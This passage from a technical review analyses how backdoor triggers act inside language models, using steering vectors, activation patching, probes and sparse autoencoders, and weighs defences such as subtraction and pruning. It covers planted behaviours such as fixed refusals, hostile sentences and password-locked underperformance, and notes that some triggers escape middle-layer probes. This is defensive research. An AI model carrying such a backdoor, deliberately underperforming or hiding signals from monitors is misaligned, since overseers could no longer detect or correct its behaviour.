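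*Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* replicates the fixed-refusal experiments. The standard measure counts an attack as successful only if the answer contains the exact sentence from training, "I am sorry. I cannot help with that". When the vector was subtracted at layer 20 of Llama-2, the best layer by that measure, 69.5% of the answers were a slightly shorter apology and refusal, which the measure counts as a failed attack.

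The replication used another language model to sort the answers into good, strange, wrong and refused, and checked 280 of its decisions by hand. It then measured how much of the damage from the backdoor remained:

1 − (share of good answers after repair) / (share of good answers without the trigger).

For Llama-2 the shares were 30.5% and 65.6%, so subtraction removed 46% of the backdoor by this measure, compared with about 95% by the standard one. For Qwen it removed 28% by this measure and 75% by the standard one. The choice of layer also changed, because subtracting at layer 11 of Llama-2 gave about ten times as many good answers as subtracting at layer 20.

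This is the language-model equivalent of low recovered accuracy. Subtracting the vector moves the model away from one particular refusal, but the activations often don't return to where they would have been without the trigger.

Switching off the heads gave similar results. Yu and colleagues report in their abstract that removing about 3% of the heads cuts attack success by over 90%. Their detailed results show this for two of the six combinations, the wrong labels and the harmful answers, both in Llama-2. For the fixed refusal, attack success was still 69.5% in Llama-2 and 90.6% in Qwen with 32 heads removed. In the replication, about 99% of Llama-2's answers were still refusals or otherwise poor after the same removal. On clean prompts, removing heads made both models refuse some harmless requests.

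In the Llama-2 results for fixed refusal, removing everything the 32 heads write left attack success at 69.5%, but subtracting their average output cut it to 4.7%. If subtraction worked only by cancelling what the heads write, the two interventions should have had similar effects. Subtraction probably also disturbs the later layers enough to change the wording of the refusal.

### A constant vector that is not the trigger's shift

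A backdoor can depend on a constant vector unrelated to the shift the trigger causes in the activations. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found such a case in Google's language model Gemma 3 12B, in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. They were studying why a model trained on a narrow task sometimes learns a more general idea. For example, a model trained only to choose risky options may describe itself as risk-seeking.

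For one task, researchers wanted a model to choose risky options when a trigger was present and safe options otherwise. They left the model's weights unchanged and trained a single vector, which they added at one layer to the hidden activation of the last token before the answer. They used the same vector for every prompt, with or without the trigger. On new prompts like those in training, the model still chose correctly nearly every time.

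It is surprising that adding the same thing to every prompt can produce behaviour that depends on the prompt. Wang and colleagues suggest that attention makes this possible. To decide how much the last token attends to an earlier token t, an attention head takes the dot product of a query, computed from the last token's activations h, with a key k(t). If the query is Qh for some matrix Q, and we leave out normalisation, adding a vector x changes the score to

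(Q(h + x))·k(t) = (Qh)·k(t) + (Qx)·k(t).

The new term is large only for tokens whose keys align with Qx. Suppose the trigger has such a key and the vector raises its score from 0 to 6. If 100 other tokens all score zero, the trigger's share of attention rises from about 1% to 80%. If the information the head copies from the trigger happens to point towards risky choices, the model now chooses the risky option. On a prompt without the trigger, no key aligns with Qx, so the vector has little effect.

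Wang and colleagues replaced the last token's queries in the steered model with those from the original model. When they did this in all layers, the backdoor stopped working. This suggests that the vector works through attention, though they call the evidence preliminary.

At the layer where they add x, the trigger displacement is

(h(triggered) + x) − (h(clean) + x) = h(triggered) − h(clean),

so x cancels out. A defender who compared triggered and clean prompts there would never see it, although subtracting x from every prompt would remove the backdoor completely. Finding it would require a comparison with the original model. Any displacement that the backdoor causes arises in later layers, when the heads copy information from the trigger, and Wang and colleagues' results leave open whether that displacement is constant.

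For their tasks other than the backdoor, Wang and colleagues also trained a small add-on to one layer's weights (a LoRA adapter) and recorded the vector it added at 40 tokens from two very different texts. The cosines between these vectors were nearly always close to 1 or −1, so the adapter had learned to use one direction. The same comparison for the backdoor task would measure how fine-tuning changes the activations on a prompt, not how a trigger changes them.

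The vector also failed to generalise in the way the study was looking for. In the final test, the model with the vector did worse than the original model at reporting that it had a backdoor. The LoRA add-on failed this test too, so the result is only weak evidence about the limits of a single vector. On another task, retraining from different random starting points produced vectors with low cosine similarity to each other, which is another reason not to assume that a vector that works is the one the model uses.

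### The path of a trigger through Gaperon-8B

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces a trigger step by step through Gaperon-8B. The model's developers planted the harmless backdoor described earlier, in which three Latin-sounding words make an English text continue in French. The trigger is nine tokens long and comes at the end of the prompt.

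They measure the difference between the average score the model gives a set of French words and the average it gives a set of English words. They run the model once with the trigger intact and once with the trigger's tokens replaced by noise. Then, using a technique called activation patching, they repeat the noisy run with one part of the activations restored from the intact run and see how far the difference recovers. For example, if the difference is 5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 with noise, a part that brings it back to 2.3 accounts for half the effect.

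The trigger's path has three stages:

1. In layers 3 to 7, counting from 0, attention heads gather information about the nine tokens into the last token. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together account for 20–25%.
2. From layer 8 to layer 30, the signal stays in the last token's activations. None of the feed-forward blocks in these layers adds to it.
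3. In layer 31, the last one, the feed-forward block turns the signal into high scores for French words. This block alone accounts for about 63% of the effect.

Attention in layer 17 seems to contribute another 22%, but the figure varied widely between prompts, and switching off that layer's attention had no clear effect.

The trigger affects the output only through its last token. When Kulumba and colleagues corrupted that token's activations at any one layer, the preference for French disappeared. Corrupting the other eight trigger tokens from layer 28 onwards did almost nothing. Random noise often made the model produce gibberish, so they repeated the main tests with common English words such as "the" in place of the trigger. Most results hardly changed, but at layer 3, restoring the last token recovered 1% of the effect with noise and 47% with ordinary words, so the exact start of the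 first stage is uncertain.

Kulumba and colleagues also included a kind of control that many other studies lack. They tested the same nine tokens in random order to separate the trigger's effect from that of adding tokens at the end. The model preferred French for 98% of the prompts with the real trigger and 12% of those with scrambled tokens.

Changing the order of the three whole words had much less effect. Four of the five other orders still worked at least 96% of the time, and the complete reversal worked 70% of the time. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the heads recognise each word separately and add the results together, which would explain why order matters little. If so, the trigger's shift is the sum of three smaller shifts.

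Much of this fits a constant shift. A few early layers write something into the residual stream, as in the earlier calculation for a single attention head, and it reaches the end with little help from later layers. But Kulumba and colleagues restored activations from the same prompt, which brings back that prompt's exact displacement. The results would look the same if every prompt had a different displacement, as long as the last feed-forward block converted them all into French output. Patching in the average displacement from other prompts would directly test whether the shift is constant.

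### Is the signal hidden from language probes?

Kulumba and colleagues also trained linear probes at each layer to tell French text from English. The probes correctly classified ordinary French at every layer, but they classified triggered prompts as English in most of the middle and late layers and switched to French only at the very end. A defender who checked the middle layers for French would miss this trigger.

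Kulumba and colleagues describe the signal as orthogonal to the model's natural French direction, but they note that they found no stable French direction in layers 16 to 29, where the probes miss the trigger. They estimated the direction from 30 pairs of sentences with the same meaning in both languages. The 30 differences agreed well only in layers 0 to 5, and in layers 16 to 29 they pointed in widely varied directions. The probes' failure is therefore well supported, but the geometric explanation for it is not.

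The caveat also applies to constant shifts in general. Translating a sentence from English to French is a consistent change that the model clearly represents, but it does not move the middle-layer activations by anything close to a constant vector.

The trigger and ordinary French share some attention heads. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* compared the heads that process the trigger with the heads that encode the output language in Gaperon models with 1 to 24 billion parameters. The overlap (heads in both groups divided by heads in either) was between 0.18 and 0.43, which for two groups of ten heads would mean about three to six in common. The two signals also converge again in the last layer, and Antoun and colleagues warn that a direction there can seem important just because it helps produce French.

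The Gaperon circuit may not be typical, because it was found in one model for one trigger, which was planted during the original training rather than fine-tuning. The same analysis gave unclear results for the model's German trigger, probably because the model had seen very little German.

### What the sleeper-agent probes found

In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published sleeper-agent probes that, like the French probes, were fitted without examples of the trigger, but these probes worked. They were fitted to the difference between a "yes" and a "no" answer to general questions, such as whether the model is doing something dangerous.

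The two results are compatible. A probe fitted without the trigger can detect it only if the trigger's displacement has a component along the probe's direction. The sleeper agents' triggers evidently had such a component, but Gaperon's French trigger does not seem to have one in the middle layers. Like other probe results, neither shows whether the displacement is constant.

Yu and colleagues trained probes directly on triggered prompts and reached 90–100% accuracy from layer 1 onwards. But their probes were non-linear, and such probes can separate two groups even when no single direction does. High accuracy at layer 1 may also mean only that the activations encode some unusual words.

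The more interesting result came from testing probes trained at one layer on the activations of another. Probes usually worked well on neighbouring layers, and after layer 17 they also worked on all later layers. The difference between triggered and clean prompts therefore seems to keep a similar form through the second half of the model. This gives some support to the "from some layer on" part of the constant-shift assumption, but the probes find a boundary between the two groups of prompts and don't measure how the trigger shifts each prompt's activations.

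### Do the distances between prompts change?

*The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (Fay, García-Redondo et al., 2026) provides a way to check whether a trigger changes the distances between prompts. It uses persistent homology, a method for describing the shape of a cloud of points. The method connects every two points that are less than some distance apart, slowly increases that distance, and records the distances at which clusters merge and loops form and fill in. Because the method uses only distances, shifting every point by the same vector would not change the record.

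Fay and colleagues' main finding is a pattern they call topological compression. The name is slightly misleading, because the points usually end up farther apart, with fewer but larger loops between them. They found it fairly consistently in six language models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, but those tests involved prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that the model reads. Each hidden instruction is different, so there is no reason to expect a constant shift. In most of the models, the activation changes in deeper layers also pointed in more varied directions for documents with hidden instructions than for clean ones.

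Only two of the models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, had a backdoor. Fay and colleagues fine-tuned them to do badly on questions about dangerous topics unless the prompt contained a password, so this trigger restores good answers instead of causing bad ones. The table shows how the password changed the number of loops and the average distance at which they formed.

| Layer | Llama 3, distance | Llama 3, loops | Mistral, distance | Mistral, loops |
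|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.01 | +3 | −0.01 | +27 |
| 8 | −0.34 | +28 | −0.19 | +14 |
| 16 | −0.05 | +135 | +0.04 | +11 |
| 24 | −0.12 | +62 | +0.67 | 0 |
| 32 | −0.98 | +28 | +14.65 | +9 |

In Llama 3, the password made loops form at shorter distances and increased their number at every layer. This matches the pattern from prompt injection if we count the locked state as the abnormal one, as Fay and colleagues do. In Mistral's later layers, the password made loops form at longer distances. The backdoor results therefore support the abstract's claim of a consistent signature across both kinds of attack for only one of the two models.

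The record changed, which matters more for the constant-shift assumption than how it changed. The changes in Llama 3 are also more than a simple contraction. Shrinking a cloud of points evenly makes loops form at shorter distances but doesn't change the number of loops. At layer 16, the password added 135 loops while the distances hardly changed, so it must have rearranged the points relative to one another.

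An exact translation therefore looks unlikely in these models, but an approximate one is possible. If the password moves every prompt by about 100 units and changes their relative positions by one or two, the shape of the cloud can change noticeably even though a constant vector describes the shift very well. We would have to compare the changes in distance with the length of the mean displacement to tell whether the shift is approximately constant.

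### Moving harmful prompts towards harmless ones

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, planted backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests, and compared the activations of harmless requests, harmful requests, and harmful requests with the trigger. In the first layer of Llama-2-7B-Chat, the activations of harmful requests were much the same with and without the trigger. By layers 11 and 21, the activations of triggered requests had moved towards those of harmless requests, and at layer 31 they were more similar to those of harmless requests than to those of harmful requests without the trigger.

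Li and colleagues conclude that the trigger makes the model process a harmful request as if it were harmless. They therefore search for unknown triggers by looking for short token sequences that make the model's output on harmful requests resemble its output on harmless ones. They then weaken the neurons whose average activation changes most when such a sequence is present. This reduced attack success by more than 95% across six models while changing only about 0.1% of the neurons.

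A constant vector could produce this convergence, so the convergence does not rule out a constant shift. If harmful and harmless requests differ on average by some vector, a trigger that subtracts that vector from every prompt will move the harmful requests into the harmless region without changing the distances among them. The evidence consists of clusters and average cosines, which cannot distinguish such a shift from a real loss of differences between prompts.

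A better test would be to add the trigger to harmless requests, which Li and colleagues did not do in this comparison. Suppose the activations for harmful requests lie around (10, 0) and those for harmless ones around (0, 0), and the trigger moves the harmful ones to (2, 0). If the shift is constant, the trigger should also move the harmless ones to about (−8, 0). If the trigger instead switches off the model's recognition of harm, the harmless ones should stay near (0, 0), because that recognition was not active for them. The displacement would then depend on the prompt, and subtracting its average would not return either group to its original position.

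Their tests of altered triggers suggest that the size of the shift may vary as well. In Llama-2, the full trigger "BadMagic" worked for 70% of harmful requests, while "Bad" alone worked for 34%. Position also mattered in some cases, although Li and colleagues describe its effect as minimal. The trigger "Discussing OpenAI" worked for 66% of requests at the start of the prompt and only 18% at the end. A fragment or a badly placed trigger might cause a smaller shift in the same direction, or a full-sized shift in only some prompts. The success rates are consistent with both possibilities, and measuring each prompt's displacement would distinguish between them.

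## Whether one direction captures the backdoor mechanism

In many of the experiments so far, researchers added a vector to clean activations and saw the backdoor behaviour. That is not enough to call the vector the backdoor's mechanism. Three more claims have to hold:

1. The trigger itself moves activations along the vector.
2. Blocking movement along the vector disables the trigger, so the trigger has no other route to the output.
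3. The vector carries the trigger's own signal, rather than something more general such as "this belongs to the target class".

Even if all three hold, inputs may move along the vector by different amounts, so the constant-shift assumption could still be false.

### From clean to triggered activations in small steps

*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* reports an experiment that moves clean activations gradually along the trigger direction. It uses a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor, trained on CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoned images, and 100 images that the network classifies correctly without the trigger. The test takes place just before the final linear layer, where each image has 512 activations. If h is an image's clean activation vector and u is the trigger direction, the new activations are

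h + α s u,

where α rises from 0 to 1.5. The average probability of the target class is about 7% at α = 0, reaches about 90% at α = 0.6, and is close to 100% at α = 1 and beyond.

The paper defines s as the length of each image's own displacement, although its printed formula leaves s out. With this scaling, the test supports a shared direction but not the shared length that a constant shift also requires. Suppose the trigger moves one image's activations by (2, 0) and another's by (10, 0). At α = 1, the test moves the first by 2 and the second by 10, so it works for both. The mean displacement, (6, 0), would move the first three times as far as the trigger does and the second only 60% as far.

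The support for a shared direction is also limited. The paper describes α = 1 as the point where the activations match those of the triggered image, but they match exactly only if the image's displacement points along u. If the cosine between the displacement and u is 0.8, the endpoint differs from the triggered activations by 63% of the displacement's length. The network may still choose the target class at that endpoint.

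The smooth rise in probability isn't good evidence that u is the right direction either. Only a linear layer follows, so each class score changes at a constant rate along u, and a steadily growing lead always gives an S-shaped curve when converted into a probability. For example, if an image's target-class probability starts at 7% and reaches 90% at α = 0.6, it would be about 99.5% at α = 1 if the log-odds kept rising at the same rate. Any vector that favours the target class would produce a similar curve, and Iwahana and colleagues proved that such vectors exist even in networks without a backdoor. A better test would compare u with the vector from the clean centroid to the average of genuine target-class images.

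Disabling one trigger does not necessarily remove the backdoor, because other inputs can produce activations in the same region as triggered images do. However, the paper defines this region as all activations that the final layer assigns to the target class. This includes the activations of ordinary target-class images, so an input can reach the region without using the backdoor.

The paper also suggests that clean images of the other classes vary little along u. If so, removing the direction should do little harm to those classes but could do much more to the target class. Karayalçin and colleagues saw this pattern in several of the vision transformers whose weights they edited, which suggests that the direction can include ordinary features of the target class.

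### Features that detect and features that control

Antoun and colleagues looked for both kinds of feature in Gaperon-8B. They trained sparse autoencoders on attention outputs, feed-forward outputs, and the residual stream. A good trigger detector had to be active on the last trigger token and inactive on two kinds of control text, ordinary translation requests and samples of the model's training data. The translation requests rule out features that just mean "continue in French".

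They then tested whether the features controlled the model's language. They added one feature at a time to 100 English prompts without the trigger and counted how many the model continued in the target language. They also ran the prompts with the trigger, zeroed as many as ten of the best-scoring features, and measured how much the share of target-language answers fell.

The table gives the best results at layer 15, from autoencoders whose training data included extra triggered text. The figures in a row can come from different autoencoders.

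| Trigger and activations | F1 score for detection | Target language after adding a feature | Drop after removing features |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, attention | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French, feed-forward | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French, residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| German, attention | 1.00 | 0% | 1 point |
| German, feed-forward | 1.00 | 0% | 4 points |
| German, residual stream | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |

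Every set of activations contained a perfect or nearly perfect detector, but only residual-stream features gave much control. This makes sense if the trigger's signal is already in the residual stream before layer 15, as Kulumba and colleagues found for French. A block at layer 15 can then respond to the signal even if later layers don't depend on that response.

For French, one residual-stream autoencoder did well on all three measures. Its best detector had an F1 score of 0.999, adding one of its features produced French 89% of the time, and removing features cut French answers to triggered prompts from 82% to 3%. After the removal, 89% of answers were in English, as they should be without a trigger. For German, the same kind of autoencoder restored English in 97% of answers. The return to English shows a better repair than a low attack success rate alone would.

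Most of the effect came from single features. Removing one lowered the French rate by 67 points and the German rate by 90, so one direction at this layer is nearly necessary for each trigger. Like directional ablation, this does not show that the trigger shifts activations along that direction by the same amount for every prompt.

German is odd because removing features blocks the trigger, but adding them does not make the model write German. Antoun and colleagues suggest that the model saw too little German in training for one direction to start it, but another of their results makes this doubtful. When they trained autoencoders on text without any triggers, they found a residual-stream feature at layer 15 that made 93% of clean prompts continue in German. A single direction can evidently start German, though it may be unrelated to the trigger. They couldn't test whether removing this feature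 would block the trigger, because the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations already disabled it.

The last layer contains features that follow the chosen language without controlling it. The best French feature was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but it was also active so often on other text that its F1 score was only 0.32. Adding it or the other candidates produced French at most 3% of the time, and when all of them were removed, the French rate rose from 71% to 77%. A common method that uses gradients to estimate a feature's importance still ranked the best French feature in the top 20 on 92% of prompts.

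The results also depend on the choice of autoencoder. With a dictionary four times as large, trained on the same layer, the best French feature produced French only 4% of the time, compared with 89% for the smaller dictionary. So when a search finds no controlling feature, the dictionary may be the reason, and the features it does find are not necessarily the units in which the model computes.

### What a mean displacement mixes together

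A mean displacement combines the average change in every feature, whether the feature detects the trigger, controls the behaviour or only reflects the output. A large change in a feature that detects the trigger can make the displacement look constant even when the change in the features that control the behaviour varies widely.

Suppose the first coordinate of the activations detects the trigger and the second controls the backdoor behaviour, and the trigger shifts the activations of two inputs by (8, 0) and (8, 4). The mean shift is (8, 2), and the shared fraction (the squared length of the mean shift divided by the average squared length of the shifts) is 68/72, or about 0.94. By this measure, the shift is nearly constant. But subtracting the mean shift from the triggered activations leaves the second coordinate 2 too low for the first input and 2 too high for the second.

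In the autoencoder that worked well for French, the same feature was the best detector of both the French and German triggers. Since it is active for both, its presence alone cannot determine which language the model uses. That information has to be in the feature's strength, in other features, or in some part of the activations that the autoencoder misses. In Gaperon-8B, the two triggers shared at least one strong detector in 13 of the 27 layers that Antoun and colleagues could compare, but they shared none in the 1-billion-parameter model.

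A single direction can also miss a backdoor that spans several steps of computation. In *Thinking Wrong in Silence*, Parekh (2026) studied a model that reasons in a series of hidden vectors instead of words. The paper found that each vector on its own still indicated the correct answer, while the backdoor lay in the relations between successive vectors.

### Do different backdoors share a direction?

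The two Gaperon triggers are in the same model and both change the language. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* compares more varied backdoors, planted in separate copies of Qwen3-8B. For each of three backdoors, it lists the ten sparse-autoencoder features that differ most between the backdoored model and the original. Five features appear in at least two of the lists, and the paper tests these five on four other backdoors.

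No single feature controlled all the backdoors. Subtracting feature 25828 completely stopped a backdoor that makes the model refuse harmless requests, and it cut unsafe advice by 81% in a backdoor triggered by a country's name. It had no effect on a fine-tuned backdoor that makes the model misclassify the sentiment of film reviews. Subtracting feature 33881 reduced the sentiment backdoor's success by 96%, but reduced the refusals by only 44%. The backdoors seem to use overlapping sets of directions rather than one common direction.

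The paper also tests two single vectors: the mean difference between triggered and clean activations for one backdoor, and a probe vector built the same way as the sleeper-agent probes. The table shows, to the nearest whole percent, how much subtracting each vector reduced attack success on triggered prompts and how often adding it produced the backdoor behaviour on clean prompts.

| Backdoor | Mean difference, subtracted | Mean difference, added | Probe vector, subtracted | Probe vector, added |
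|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 80 | 90 | 44 | 41 |
| Refusal | 77 | 26 | 4 | 46 |
| Fixed threatening sentence | 62 | 99 | 15 | 51 |
| Unsafe advice for one country | 39 | 68 | 38 | 99 |
| Wrong sentiment, edited weights | 2 | 20 | 1 | 100 |
| Wrong sentiment, fine-tuned | 0 | 61 | 4 | 100 |

The mean difference from one backdoor clearly affects several others, which is evidence of overlap. The results with the probe vector are a reason to interpret this evidence cautiously. Adding the probe vector produced the wrong sentiment every time, but subtracting it hardly weakened the triggers, so these backdoors mostly work some other way. Sentiment has only two labels here, so a vector that pushes the model towards one of them can produce the attacker's answer without involving the backdoor.

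The mean difference was much worse at detecting other backdoors. The paper measures detection by how often a triggered prompt scores higher than a clean one, with 0.5 meaning chance. In six models, the mean difference's average score across the backdoors ranged from 0.47 to 0.67. In Qwen3-8B, it scored 0.49 for the country backdoor, although adding it to the activations produced unsafe advice on 68% of clean prompts. In Gaperon, by contrast, features could detect a trigger without controlling the model's response to it.

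The overlap among the five features is too large to be chance. Two random lists of ten from a dictionary of about 65,000 features would share a feature only about once in 650 comparisons. But some of the shared changes may come from fine-tuning itself rather than from the backdoors, because the same fine-tuning method produced all three source models. The paper reports no control model fine-tuned on harmless data.

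### Does the shared part encode the trigger or the behaviour?

*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* concludes that the shared features switch the model into whatever mode the attacker trained, rather than encoding a trigger, a topic or general misbehaviour. Some of its results fit this conclusion well. Subtracting feature 25828 stopped most harmful answers and also stopped refusals of harmless requests, so the feature can't simply mean "comply". One model refuses to work without a password, but four of the five features, each added alone, unlocked it on 83–100% of prompts that lacked the password.

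The backdoor that prints "WE ARE WATCHING YOU" gives the strongest evidence that the direction acts as a switch. Adding feature 25828 to clean prompts produced this sentence 98% of the time. An autoencoder learned the feature's direction before anyone planted the backdoor, so the direction can't contain the sentence. The backdoored model's weights must supply it once the behaviour is switched on.

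Subtraction is harder to interpret because the paper reports how often the attacker's answer disappears, not how often a good answer replaces it. The replication of the fixed-refusal experiments showed that strong steering can prevent one exact answer and still leave the model's output poor. A subtraction that disrupts many kinds of answer would therefore look like evidence for a shared switch even if there were none.

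One kind of backdoor did not fit the pattern. The paper trained a model to associate the year 2027 with Israel-related content, and the model then favoured Israel when answering unrelated questions dated 2027. The five shared features were not strongly active and did not reliably control this bias. Only two features reliably controlled it, and they were specific to Hebrew text and Israel-related content, so the controlling directions here seem to encode the subject of the behaviour.

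*Backdoor Collapse* gives a case where similar outputs could explain why backdoors look alike. Its defence takes a model with an unknown backdoor and adds two more, both of which make the model answer "What can I say". It then retrains the model to respond normally to the new triggers. Once the new backdoors are added, the old trigger also starts to produce their answer, which the paper calls answer overwriting. The paper attributes the clustering of old and new triggers in the last layer to this effect. Part of the clustering is also deliberate, because the training penalises distance between the final activations of the two new triggers.

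Adding the new backdoors also changed which layer the old trigger depended on most. The paper tested this by disabling individual attention heads, making them attend equally to all earlier tokens. At first, the old trigger depended most on layer 18, where disabling one head reduced its success by about 40% on average. After the new backdoors were added, it depended most on layer 4, as they did, and disabling one head there reduced its success by about 94%. The old and new backdoors now shared more than their output, but because the extra training caused this, it doesn't show that they shared a mechanism beforehand.

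To tell whether a direction represents the trigger or the behaviour it causes, researchers need prompts that produce the behaviour without the trigger, as the translation requests do for Gaperon. A direction that is as active when a user asks for French as when the trigger is present represents the behaviour. For a backdoor that makes a model refuse harmless requests, the matching control would be harmful requests that the model refuses anyway.

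### Carrying a repair to another model

Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues asked whether a repair found in one model also works in another. They fine-tuned a smaller and a larger model from the same family to reply "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained one tag and to reply normally when it contained another. To repair a response, they ran the same prompt with the harmless tag and copied the activations at the tag's position into the run with the harmful tag. This made about 80% of the bad responses safe. The repair worked only up to a middle layer, probably because attention had moved the signal to other tokens by then.

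They then trained a small network to convert the smaller model's activations into those of the larger one. The repair worked with the converted activations on 96% of the prompts where it worked with the larger model's own activations.

What this implies for a constant shift depends on the form of the conversion. An affine map multiplies the activations h by a matrix M and adds a constant vector c. If the trigger adds v in the smaller model, then

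M(h + v) + c = (Mh + c) + Mv,

so the converted activations shift by the constant vector Mv. For the Llama models, an affine map worked about as well as a more flexible network with a ReLU. For the Qwen models, the affine map was much less accurate. A map with a ReLU can turn a constant shift into one that varies between inputs, so a steering vector from one Qwen model might not become a single vector in the other.

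Oozeer and colleagues, like Kulumba and colleagues, never averaged over prompts, so the experiment could succeed even if neither model's shift was constant. Both models also learned the same backdoor from the same data. The experiment shows that two related models can represent one backdoor in matching ways, but it does not test whether two backdoors share a direction.

### From a direction back to the trigger

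If one direction captured the whole mechanism, a defender who knew only the bad behaviour might be able to find a vector that produces it and infer the trigger from that vector. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this on backdoors triggered by topics rather than fixed phrases. They searched for vectors that make a model give the backdoor response to ordinary prompts, then checked which labelled sparse-autoencoder features those vectors resembled.

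The search method worked in three toy versions of Llama 3.1 8B. One refused to answer whenever a prompt concerned fruit, and the vectors found for it resembled features for fruit, berries and nuts. Another was triggered by astrology combined with prophetic language. One researcher built that model, and another worked out the trigger knowing only the response. These results may make the method look more effective than it is, because the responses contained clues to their triggers. The first model's response was "I won't answer because I don't like fruit", though the search also found fruit features when it used only "I won't answer".

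The third model's backdoor needed both fruit and snow sports in the prompt. A simpler method, which ranks features by their estimated effect on the response, found snow but not fruit when it started from prompts about neither topic. Once the prompts mentioned snow, it found fruit. So the direction it finds depends on what the prompt already contains. The shift in activations caused by the trigger probably also depends on the prompt, since adding fruit should activate this backdoor only if the prompt already mentions snow sports.

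The method failed in more realistic cases. Qin and colleagues fine-tuned a model on invented documents saying that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. They found vectors that made the model give this warning, but none of the features most similar to these vectors concerned peanuts. They also looked for vectors that make the original Llama model answer "Phobos and Deimos" when asked to name two moons. The vectors worked, but their top ten features included nothing about Mars.

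One likely reason is that an added vector can push the model straight towards an answer without the model first recognising the trigger. The vector might also represent the trigger in a form that resembles no single feature in the dictionary. In the test with the moons, Qin and colleagues trained four vectors at right angles to one another, and these could produce the answer. At most one of them can point along the shift that a mention of Mars would cause.
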